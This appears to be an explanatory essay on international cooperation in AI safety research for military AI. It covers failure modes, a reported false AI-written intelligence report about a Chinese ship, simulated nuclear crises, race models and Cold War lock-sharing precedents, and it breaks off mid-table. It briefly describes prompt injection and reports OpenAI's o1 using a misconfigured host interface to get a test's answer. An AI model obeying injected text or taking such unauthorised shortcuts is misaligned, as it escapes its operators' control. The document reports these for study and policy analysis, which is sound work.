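# International cooperation on AI safety research as a way to make military AI more reliable

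## Why AI can be unreliable in military and other sensitive roles

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, propose targets, draft reports, guard networks and plan supplies. Much of the recent growth in this use comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text piece by piece using patterns learned from a huge body of writing. These systems fail in ways that even their developers cannot always predict. AI safety research is technical work to find, measure, prevent and contain those failures. Some researchers and officials think that states, including rivals, should do part of this work together to make the models that militaries use more dependable. Others fear that joint work would give adversaries secrets or useful know-how.

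Militaries already use AI routinely in war. During the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command also used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations.

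### What reliability means

Reliability is how consistently a system does its intended job under the conditions in which people will use it. Capability is the most a system can do when all goes well. A model that solves a hard problem once in ten attempts is capable of solving it, but is not reliable enough for an officer who needs the right answer the first time.

The more targets an AI tool nominates, the more mistakes even a low error rate produces. Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, reported that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. If a hypothetical tool nominated 1,000 targets in a day and got 99 percent of them right, that would be an impressive score on most tests, but ten targets would still be wrong.

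Security means keeping outsiders from stealing, altering or hijacking a system. It overlaps with reliability in war, because a reliable system must work even when an enemy is trying to deceive its sensors, but a secure system can still make mistakes. Reliability is also separate from lawfulness. A tool that located every hospital would be highly reliable, but using it to bomb them would normally be a war crime.

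### Four sensitive roles

A sensitive role is one in which a model's error could cause deaths, escalation or the failure of critical services. Sensitivity depends on how the model is used, so the same chatbot has a sensitive role when it summarises intercepted messages and an ordinary one when it drafts a canteen notice.

In targeting support, software combines data from many sources and proposes what to strike. A wrong proposal can kill civilians or the attacker's own troops, while a missed target may leave a missile launcher free to fire. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, mostly students, by Klare's count. Many critics blamed AI, but former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said people were at fault, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti,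 2026). Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had built the coordinates from outdated intelligence. On that evidence, Minab was not an AI failure, but it shows that a fast targeting process depends on accurate records and that somebody has to check them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, The Decoder reports.

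Errors in intelligence analysis cause harm indirectly. When a document contains a false finding, the finding looks like any other fact to people who did not write the document, and they base their plans on it.

Early warning systems are the sensors and software that leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way, and nuclear command is the chain through which they would order a response. Leaders can have only minutes to check an alarm, and real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm will be false. A system that checked for an attack once a minute and made only one error per million checks would still raise a false alarm about every two years. Even if a human makes the launch decision, a model used earlier in the process can distort the assessment on which that decision is based, as a commentary in War on the Rocks, a site on defence and strategy, points out. How far such use has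 gone is unclear. According to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, an internal Pentagon memo hinted that Anthropic's AI was in use in areas including nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare, but this does not show whether the model did anything more than paperwork.

In cyber defence, software watches networks for intruders and increasingly acts on what it finds. If it misses an intrusion, the attacker stays in the network. If it mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, it may cut off a hospital or a power company, and an automatic counter-attack could hit computers in an uninvolved country.

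### Where the failures come from

Developers train a model by adjusting it until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. This doesn't guarantee good behaviour on inputs unlike those examples, and war constantly produces such inputs, such as new decoys, smoke, damaged equipment and an enemy who has changed his habits. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes a test of a detection system that engineers had spent days training on Marines walking around. Eight Marines then had to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight because it had learned to recognise only people who were walking.

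Those Marines were playing, but a serious opponent can study a model and design inputs to break it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018) showed that a few black and white stickers on a stop sign could make an image classifier label it a speed limit sign. Language models have a similar weakness to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document that the model is asked to read, and the model follows it. This is a risk for intelligence agencies because they feed their models a great deal of material that other people wrote.

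AI can also be unreliable because it may reach its goal in a way that nobody authorised. This matters most for agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. When OpenAI tested its o1 model on a hacking exercise in 2024, a fault stopped the target machine from starting. According to OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024), the model found a misconfigured control interface on the host computer and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer. This was harmless in a laboratory, but in 2026 agents under test broke into the systems of real organisations. On a military network, the other side could mistake an unauthorised shortcut for a deliberate attack.

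Language models also make confident false statements, called hallucinations. Training rewards text that fits patterns in the training data, and false text often fits them well. Models present invented facts in the same tone as real ones, so readers can't tell them apart by style.

AI errors do more harm when users don't check for them. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results, and rely on a model's output even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Defense One also describes a Princeton paper which found that chatbots that flatter and agree with users left them falsely confident in their existing views. The value of keeping a human in the loop therefore depends on whether that person still checks the output after months of using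 a system that is usually right.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

Both of these last failures appear in a widely cited episode. The War on the Rocks commentary mentions in passing that, in the spring of 2026, the United States and China came close to war over an intelligence report that an AI model had written and got wrong. The claim comes from a single CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 18 September 2026).

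Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who put intelligence about a Chinese vessel's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public material with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, and circulated it. American forces prepared to intercept the ship in the Middle East. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

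CNN's account relies on four unnamed people, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the manifest intelligence originated, answered its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Other outlets retell CNN's account and add no independent evidence. Some retellings are also more dramatic. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) describes only the near-boarding, while The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* opens with a reference to World War III. The claim that the incident almost started a war is one source's opinion, and nobody can know how Beijing would have responded.

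Given those limits, the story is a plausible, singly sourced report of a near miss at sea, not an established fact that AI almost caused a war. The second use of the chatbot is probably the most useful detail for thinking about reliability, because it put the error from the first use into a format that military readers had learned to trust. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* relays further remarks by CNN's sources. Several thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and officials said that no single set of standards exists for verifying the tools' output. A better model would have helped, and so would a rule requiring someone to check the manifest before the aircraft took off.

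Within two days, Chinese analysts were citing the episode in the state-run Global Times as grounds for joint work on AI safety (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*).

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't run controlled experiments on real nuclear crises, so they test AI models in simulated ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

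On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose actions from a ladder of 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw only verbal descriptions of the options, not numbers. Payne also built in accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and only the side that suffered the accident knew about it.

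The table gives the share of games in which each model crossed four thresholds, in Payne's count.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95 percent of games both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, meaning alerts, posturing and demonstrations, which falls well short of using a weapon. The percentages are consistent with fourteen appearances per model, counting a game against itself as two. Gemini's 7 percent is therefore one game, in which it deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2's 14 percent is two games, and both results came from the accident rule. In one, GPT-5.2 had ordered strikes it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the program's random escalation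 turned the order into a full exchange.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The effect of deadlines bears most directly on reliability. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every match against its rivals. In games with a fixed last turn, it used them every time and won 75 percent. Testing it only in open-ended games would have suggested that it was cautious.

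Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the surrounding story, because the deadlines were part of the scenarios. He still thinks time is the better explanation, because each model's habits stayed consistent across scenarios. The study also covered only twenty-one games, and the models played heads of government in a contest with a winner and a loser, whereas militaries mostly use them as analysts and assistants to people who can overrule them. A simulation cannot show how often a real staff would follow such advice, or whether a model would behave the same way in a real command centre. Earlier studies with other designs found similar results. As Payne summarises them, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found escalatory tendencies in several models, and Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found models more aggressive than human national security experts in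 a US–China scenario, and highly sensitive to its framing. It seems fair to conclude that the tendency is real in this kind of setting, but it would be unwise to assume that the percentages apply in others.

### Kinds of cooperation

None of these failures is peculiar to one country's software, which is why proposals for joint research keep coming up. The proposals differ in what they would require. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of cooperation that politicians tend to conflate, coordination and collaboration. Parties that coordinate acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, then pursue them independently and in parallel, while parties that collaborate do the work jointly. The distinction is practical, although Bucknall and colleagues admit that scholars have reached little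 consensus on these terms.

Their example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses but did not set up a joint project to act on it. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. A state can sign a statement without giving anyone access to its systems, but a joint test usually involves sharing methods, people or access, which raises concerns about exposing secrets.

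Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials, who can commit their governments and so speak carefully. The American and Chinese governments held Track I talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track II talks involve only people outside government, such as academics, retired officers and company scientists. They can propose ideas that no official would risk raising, and the talks bind nobody. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from China and Western countries issue consensus statements. Track 1.5 talks bring together outside experts and officials, who often attend in a private capacity, so that a government can hear an idea without having to respond to it.

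## The argument that shared research keeps unreliable models out, and the case against it

Joint tests and expert talks make military AI more reliable only if they change what a defence ministry does when it has a promising but half-tested model and suspects that a rival has one too. Supporters of cooperation expect that they would. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. A state that fears falling behind puts models into service before it has finished testing them.
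2. Joint research finds faults faster and more cheaply, because each side has methods and experience that the other lacks.
3. Common tests expose an unfit model before it enters service, while rejecting it is still cheap.
4. A state that knows its rival also tests is under less pressure to skip its own tests.
5. A failure on either side can harm both, so each side gains when the other has fewer.

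Much depends on states' fear of falling behind rivals, because a state under no pressure could test for longer. Imbrie and Kania worried that military powers would rush out "unsafe, untested, or unreliable" systems to gain an advantage in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety, and that companies are already visibly doing so.

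However, armies may adopt AI more slowly than start-ups do. Imbrie and Kania concede that bureaucracy and the difficulty of testing may slow military adoption. Carelessness also has causes other than rivalry. For instance, nothing in CNN's account of the false report about a Chinese ship suggests that fear of falling behind China contributed.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed how 338 people, playing in pairs, behaved in such a race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round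 after that had a one in five chance of being the last.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, and that players' general attitudes to risk would show in their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The opponent's last move was a much better guide to what players did. In the fullest analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 when the players were level. Falling behind also seemed to matter, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the findings need to be tested again. The players also bore their risks alone and had no military staff to advise them. Still, reassurance about a rival would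 matter to people who respond to a rival's recklessness with their own.

Some people deny that speed is the danger. They argue that the stronger side deters attack, so a state that slows down for safety checks makes itself vulnerable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes this view in order to dispute it. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Brundage, worries more about a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals have. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. Her argument counts against slowing down but in favour of sharing information.

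An AI race can also prevent cooperation that might calm it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research. If so, joint research will be easiest to start before states badly need it.

### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers. States A and B each have a new model and must choose whether to test it first or field it early. Each state loses 20 from a serious failure, whichever state's model caused it. An untested model has 0.10 expected failures and a tested one 0.02. If only one state fields its model early, it gains 4 from being first and the other loses 4.

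The table shows the result for A. The game is symmetrical, so B faces the same choice.

| | B tests | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | −0.8 | −6.4 |
| A fields early | +1.6 | −4.0 |

Each number is what A gains or loses by its timing, minus 20 times the two models' combined expected failures. When both states test, the expected total is 0.04 failures, which lowers each state's payoff by 0.8. When A fields early and B tests, the expected total is 0.12 failures, which reduces A's gain of 4 by 2.4, to 1.6.

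A does better by fielding early whatever B does. If B tests, A gets 1.6 by fielding early and −0.8 by testing. If B fields early, A gets −4 by fielding early and −6.4 by testing. The same is true for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both field early and each loses 4, although each would have lost only 0.8 if both had tested.

Now suppose that joint research gives the two states shared test methods and tools, which make testing much quicker. Skipping the tests then gives a state only a short head start, worth 1 instead of 4. Testing still prevents 0.08 expected failures, which is worth 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 to the state that does it. Since 1.6 is more than the 1 it gives up, each state tests, and expected failures across both states fall from 0.20 to 0.04. Both states will test whenever the advantage of fielding first is below 1.6, even if neither trusts the other or wishes it well.

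Suppose next that the head start is worth 1 and both states test, but a new round of research improves the models themselves, cutting expected failures to 0.04 for an untested model and 0.01 for a tested one. Both kinds are safer than before, but testing now prevents only 0.03 failures, worth 0.6. That is less than the head start, so both states go back to fielding early. Total expected failures rise from 0.04 to 0.08, and each state's expected loss doubles from 0.8 to 1.6.

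The effect of the research depends on the starting point. If the head start had still been worth 4, both states would have been fielding early anyway, and the same research would have cut expected failures from 0.20 to 0.08. A big enough improvement also avoids the trap. Once an untested model has fewer than 0.02 expected failures, two untested models are safer than the two tested models were before the research. If the research also reduced the value of the head start below 0.6, both states would keep testing and could expect only 0.02 failures between them. It is therefore useful to ask whether a joint project will make testing quicker or make untested models look good enough to field.

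In this example, each state's best choice is the same whatever its rival does, so learning that the rival is testing would not change its decision. The claim about reassurance requires different numbers. Suppose a state gains only 1 from being first but loses 4 from being second, as might be true if it cares more about avoiding surprise than achieving it. With the original failure rates, it should test if its rival tests, because it gives up 1 to avoid losing 1.6. If its rival rushes to field its system, it should rush too, to avoid losing 4. Both states testing and both states rushing are now stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. A state will rush if it thinks the chance that its rival will rush is greater than one in five. Good evidence that the rival is testing could therefore be very valuable.

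### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Economists and political scientists have studied these effects in more elaborate models of technology races. An early and influential one is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, several competitors each choose a level of safety, and cutting safety improves a competitor's chance of winning. Each cut encourages the other competitors to cut too, in a race to the bottom.

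In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when safety research makes such a race less dangerous. In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. In every period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology its knowledge allows, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version carries the highest risk of disaster. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and no longer causes disasters.

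Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the other state loses e, a number between 0 and 1. Stafford and colleagues call e "enmity", a measure of how much a state minds its rival's victory. Because e is below 1, both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

In one set of calculations, the leader starts at level 2, the laggard starts at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states always use it. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold off until it catches up. Above about 20 percent, the leader can wait too, and if the laggard draws level, both use only the weaker version. A safety advance that lowers the risk from just above 20 percent to just below 17 therefore leads both states to return to the most powerful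 version, which raises the overall chance of disaster. Where the race could settle into several patterns, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, so these are best-case results.

Economists use the term risk compensation for this tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. It is less of a problem in this race when enmity is higher. Bitter rivals are willing to use very dangerous versions anyway, so making those versions safer is more likely to reduce the total risk. Milder competitors were already holding back, and a modest advance in safety can end their restraint. This is awkward for diplomacy because it suggests safety research helps most reliably between the states that find it hardest to cooperate.

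A related model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe suggests some caution about the possibility that total risk rises. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains this model, in which developers choose between safety and performance. A safety breakthrough lets them build the same system with less risk, or a more powerful system with the old risk. Competition pushes them towards more power, which can cancel the whole safety benefit. Any safety improvement reduces risk if developers are already pushing performance as far as they practically can, but if they have been holding back, only large improvements are guaranteed to help.

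In a footnote, however, Modeling Cooperation calls a net rise in risk an edge case that is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins. The reversal in the worked example also depends on the simplifying assumption that each state tests fully or not at all. A real ministry could cut a six-month trial to four months, and the benefit of the research would then shrink gradually. Competition will probably offset some of the benefit of shared research, but an outright increase in accidents seems to require special conditions.

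*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a similar, newer argument by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who study two firms that choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. The firms can go on racing forever only when the risk is low. Making a race less dangerous without changing its rewards may therefore keep it going. However, the study models companies, and states have other reasons to slow down or speed up.

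### What each side knows about the other

Joint testing would give each state some knowledge of the other's systems, and whether that is good depends on what they learn. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races in which states know nothing about capabilities, know only their own, or know both their own and their rivals'.

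Each state begins with a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance, so its performance is k = x − s. State i's chance of winning against state j is

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and m is what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. When m is small, luck matters a lot, and when m is large, a slight lead in performance almost guarantees victory. The winner then uses the technology. With probability s it works, and otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for both states. A successful winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η (eta) stands for enmity.

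In an extremely decisive race where both competitors' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a leader with a lead of 0.9 chooses complete safety. With a lead of 0.45, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.09, the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

Publishing capabilities therefore eases the pressure to cut safety when states discover they are far apart, but leads them to cut safety to win when they discover they are close. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with the late stages of a race and with technologies that people already understand well.

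The researchers illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American officials could not check this, believed they were far behind, and built missiles in a hurry. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Honest disclosure might have prevented that race. But when the Soviet Union openly showed what it could do by launching the satellite Sputnik, the United States was close behind and rushed to launch its own within four months. These cases show how the effects could work, but they don't prove the theory, because the researchers picked them as illustrations.

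In the argument for cooperation, states are reassured by knowing that a rival tests its model. But a shared test that publishes scores also reveals how capable the model is. For two closely matched states, it may be safer to compare test procedures than results.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, since the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's race find it harder to sustain a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. Checking a rival's testing is difficult too. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, argue that military and civilian AI are so closely intertwined that effective monitoring would expose military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, such as verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware.

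In the basic model of this race, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in a real military rivalry both armies will field their AI systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices affect the risk as well, safety generally fell, because each state received only part of the benefit of its own care. *Information in Risky Technology Races* concludes that in that case policymakers should pay more attention to the more capable states, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. It also warns against relying too heavily on any single model of a race.

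That warning matters because these races are over technologies that could transform the balance of power. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect much less corner-cutting over a next-generation fighter jet or tank, where losing the race matters little. A program that plans spare-parts deliveries is closer to the tank in this respect. Arguments based on racing apply better to systems that leaders think could decide a war.

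### What Imbrie and Kania proposed

Imbrie and Kania wrote before military offices used chatbots, and they mostly had autonomous vehicles and weapons in mind. One of their examples is Poseidon, a Russian underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead and navigate by itself. They wanted the United States to discuss AI safety with China and Russia even though it distrusted both. An article on CSET's website describes how the talks could develop.

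They would begin with definitions, since officials who mean different things by "safety" can't agree on much. China's approach, for example, covers effects on social stability as well as technical reliability. They would then move on to greater openness about how each country designs and uses military AI, and to small joint projects to review existing research and share good practice. One suggested topic is how to verify and validate autonomous vehicles, which means checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need.

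Experts acting unofficially, sometimes joined by officials, would discuss specific technical problems. These include reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that earns a high score without doing the task; robustness when conditions change; and scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise systems whose work they can't fully check. Governments would also support common methods of test and evaluation, which armed forces could later discuss with each other. AI safety could be added to existing talks on nuclear weapons and cyber security.

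If all this worked, the countries could set up channels to share research that makes unintended use less likely, such as work on failsafe mechanisms or on algorithms that supervise other algorithms. Imbrie and Kania cite as a precedent the coded weapon locks that the United States offered to share during the Cold War.

Imbrie and Kania want each side in the dialogue to give roughly as much as it receives, and governments to review regularly whether the talks achieve anything. They also want American participants to protect their devices, watch for espionage, and raise China's use of AI for censorship and for surveillance of Uighurs. They found that no single US government office seemed to keep track of all these conversations, so officials might never hear a useful idea from an unofficial meeting.

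This plan is attractive because its early steps cost little and a government can stop if they fail. However, those steps also do the least for reliability, since agreeing on a glossary does not reveal faults in a targeting system. Common tests and shared safeguards are the most likely to help, but they come late and raise the hardest questions about helping an opponent.

### Does better reliability arm a rival?

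Imbrie and Kania themselves raise the objection that cooperation may reduce accidents but may also make machine learning more reliable, and so help competitors field military AI faster and use it more effectively. If a country shares a fix that stops a targeting tool from mistaking buses for missile launchers, a competitor can use the same fix to identify that country's launchers. *Topics for track IIs*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that unofficial talks might also spread knowledge of how to build systems with more offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities.

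The usual reply is that a rival's accidents are dangerous for everyone. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may wish to make its competitors safer to protect itself. The strength of this reply depends on what the AI is used for. A false alarm in a rival's early warning system could start a nuclear war, so each side benefits if the other's warnings are accurate. But if a rival's targeting software wastes missiles on decoys, that helps its enemies, unless the stray missiles hit civilians or a third country and widen the war.

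In the worked example, a rival that starts testing reduces its expected failures by 0.08, which lowers the other state's expected harm by 1.6 if failures hurt both states. Helping the rival is then worthwhile as long as the help makes its forces more dangerous by less than 1.6. If the rival's failures hurt only itself, any help leaves the other state worse off. Either way, each state has the same reason to test its own models, so shared harm matters mainly for deciding whether to help the other side.

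Another reply is that the rival will field the system anyway, in which case safety research prevents accidents without hastening deployment. Imbrie and Kania leave this open, saying that how much different countries care about reliability when they field weapons needs more study. The answer may vary between weapons, since making a weapon more reliable removes a restraint only if unreliability was holding back its deployment. Stafford and colleagues observe that major powers have held back from fully autonomous robotic weapons because they fear mistakes, and that partial progress on safety could persuade governments to deploy them while serious risks remain.

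*Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that shared research can make a race either riskier or safer by helping a laggard catch up. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard usually waits, and helping it catch up makes the race riskier. If enmity is high and the laggard's less advanced technology already works fairly well, the laggard will gamble on that technology, but it becomes more careful once it draws level. Sharing an advance with such a laggard could therefore make both sides safer. Stafford and colleagues warn against a general policy of helping laggards. They would rather see states reduce hostility, and in their model doing so never increases the risk.

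States can also be selective about what they share and when. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait until a safety method cuts the risk substantially, instead of releasing each small advance. They also suggest making a less powerful version of a system safer, so that states choose it over a more dangerous one. This approach works best when the safety method adds little to performance. Safety and performance are hard to separate in practice, because engineers can also use a good safety test to find what to fix.

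Finally, the leader could ask for something in return for sharing research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares some technical knowledge and the laggard agrees not to pursue a particular dangerous technology. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for leading are large, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. The leader would also need a way to check that the laggard had stopped, and software is easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

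## What nuclear rivals shared to prevent accidents

American governments have had to decide several times whether to help a nuclear rival make its weapons safer. They told the Soviet Union how to lock a weapon against unauthorised use, and after the Cold War they let American weapons designers work with their Russian counterparts. China asked for help with the same kind of lock, and American officials refused. These are probably the closest precedents for sharing AI safety research with a military rival. In each case officials had to weigh the danger of the rival having an accident against what it might gain from the help.

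### A lock for a nuclear weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device in or on a nuclear weapon that stops anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. It guards against a thief, a rogue officer or an ally who seizes the weapon, and does not make the weapon more powerful or accurate. A hotline instead helps leaders talk after a crisis has begun.

American officials originally worried about their allies. The United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, sometimes under fairly loose guard. Officials wanted the locks to prevent "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. The White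 House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records Kennedy's decision to buy locks for every weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American troops.

The most basic early PAL was an electromechanical switch with a single four-digit code. A version for aircraft let the crew enter the code from a controller in the cockpit. A thief with enough time could try all 10,000 combinations, or could open the weapon and try to wire around the switch.

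Later designs made both attacks much harder. Some encrypt settings that the weapon needs to fire properly, so a thief who cuts out the lock still lacks them. Others wreck the weapon if someone tampers with it. An engineer could explain the early switch to an outsider with a rough sketch, but explaining the later designs would require describing how the weapon arms and fires, which is among the secrets nuclear states guard most closely.

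The Soviet Union learned about the early locks on U.S. nuclear weapons from a public speech. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Kennedy administration hoped that Soviet leaders would fit similar locks to their own weapons. McNaughton explained the principle without providing drawings, since Soviet engineers hardly needed them.

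RAND's description of this episode as cooperation is generous, because the two governments had no agreed goal and did no joint work. The speech's effect is also hard to judge. The Soviet Union did develop its own controls, but Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want locks, having never much trusted their officers with nuclear weapons.

### Ding's explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies competition over technology, asks in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why states sometimes share such devices with rivals and sometimes withhold them. His explanation starts with the technology, while most others start with politics.

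Some safety devices are simple enough that one government can help another without seeing its weapons. It can explain that a coded switch is possible and worth having, and the other government's engineers can build one themselves. More complex devices depend on the details of a particular weapon and on tacit knowledge, the skills engineers learn through practice and find hard to write down. To pass on that knowledge, specialists from the two countries would have to work closely together for a long time, and any conversation could reveal how a weapon is built. Ding argues that this succeeds only when the scientists already know and trust each other. A government may therefore be unable to help a rival even when it wants to.

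China's warheads in the early 1990s were at the difficult end of this scale. The best account is Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and championed many of the exchanges he describes. From talks with Chinese weapons specialists, he and his colleagues concluded that China relied on careful handling to keep its weapons safe and had not designed much safety into them. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, meaning that they could produce a significant nuclear yield if their explosive accidentally went off at a single point. One-point safety depends on how the explosive and the nuclear material fit together, so an outsider can't do much to improve it without learning the design.

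Ding compares how the United States dealt with four countries. The table shows what each case required, alongside the two obvious rival explanations, political cost and the risk of spreading nuclear weapons.

| Case | Help required | Political cost in Washington | Proliferation risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | A description of the principle | Low | Low, as it already had a large arsenal | The United States described the locks |
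| Russia, 1990s | Long work between specialists | Low after the Soviet collapse | Helping seemed to reduce it | A wide programme |
| China, 1980s and 1990s | Equipment or detailed advice | High by the late 1990s | Disputed | Refusal of locks, then a narrow programme |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Equipment or detailed advice | High | High | Refusal of locks, but other help |

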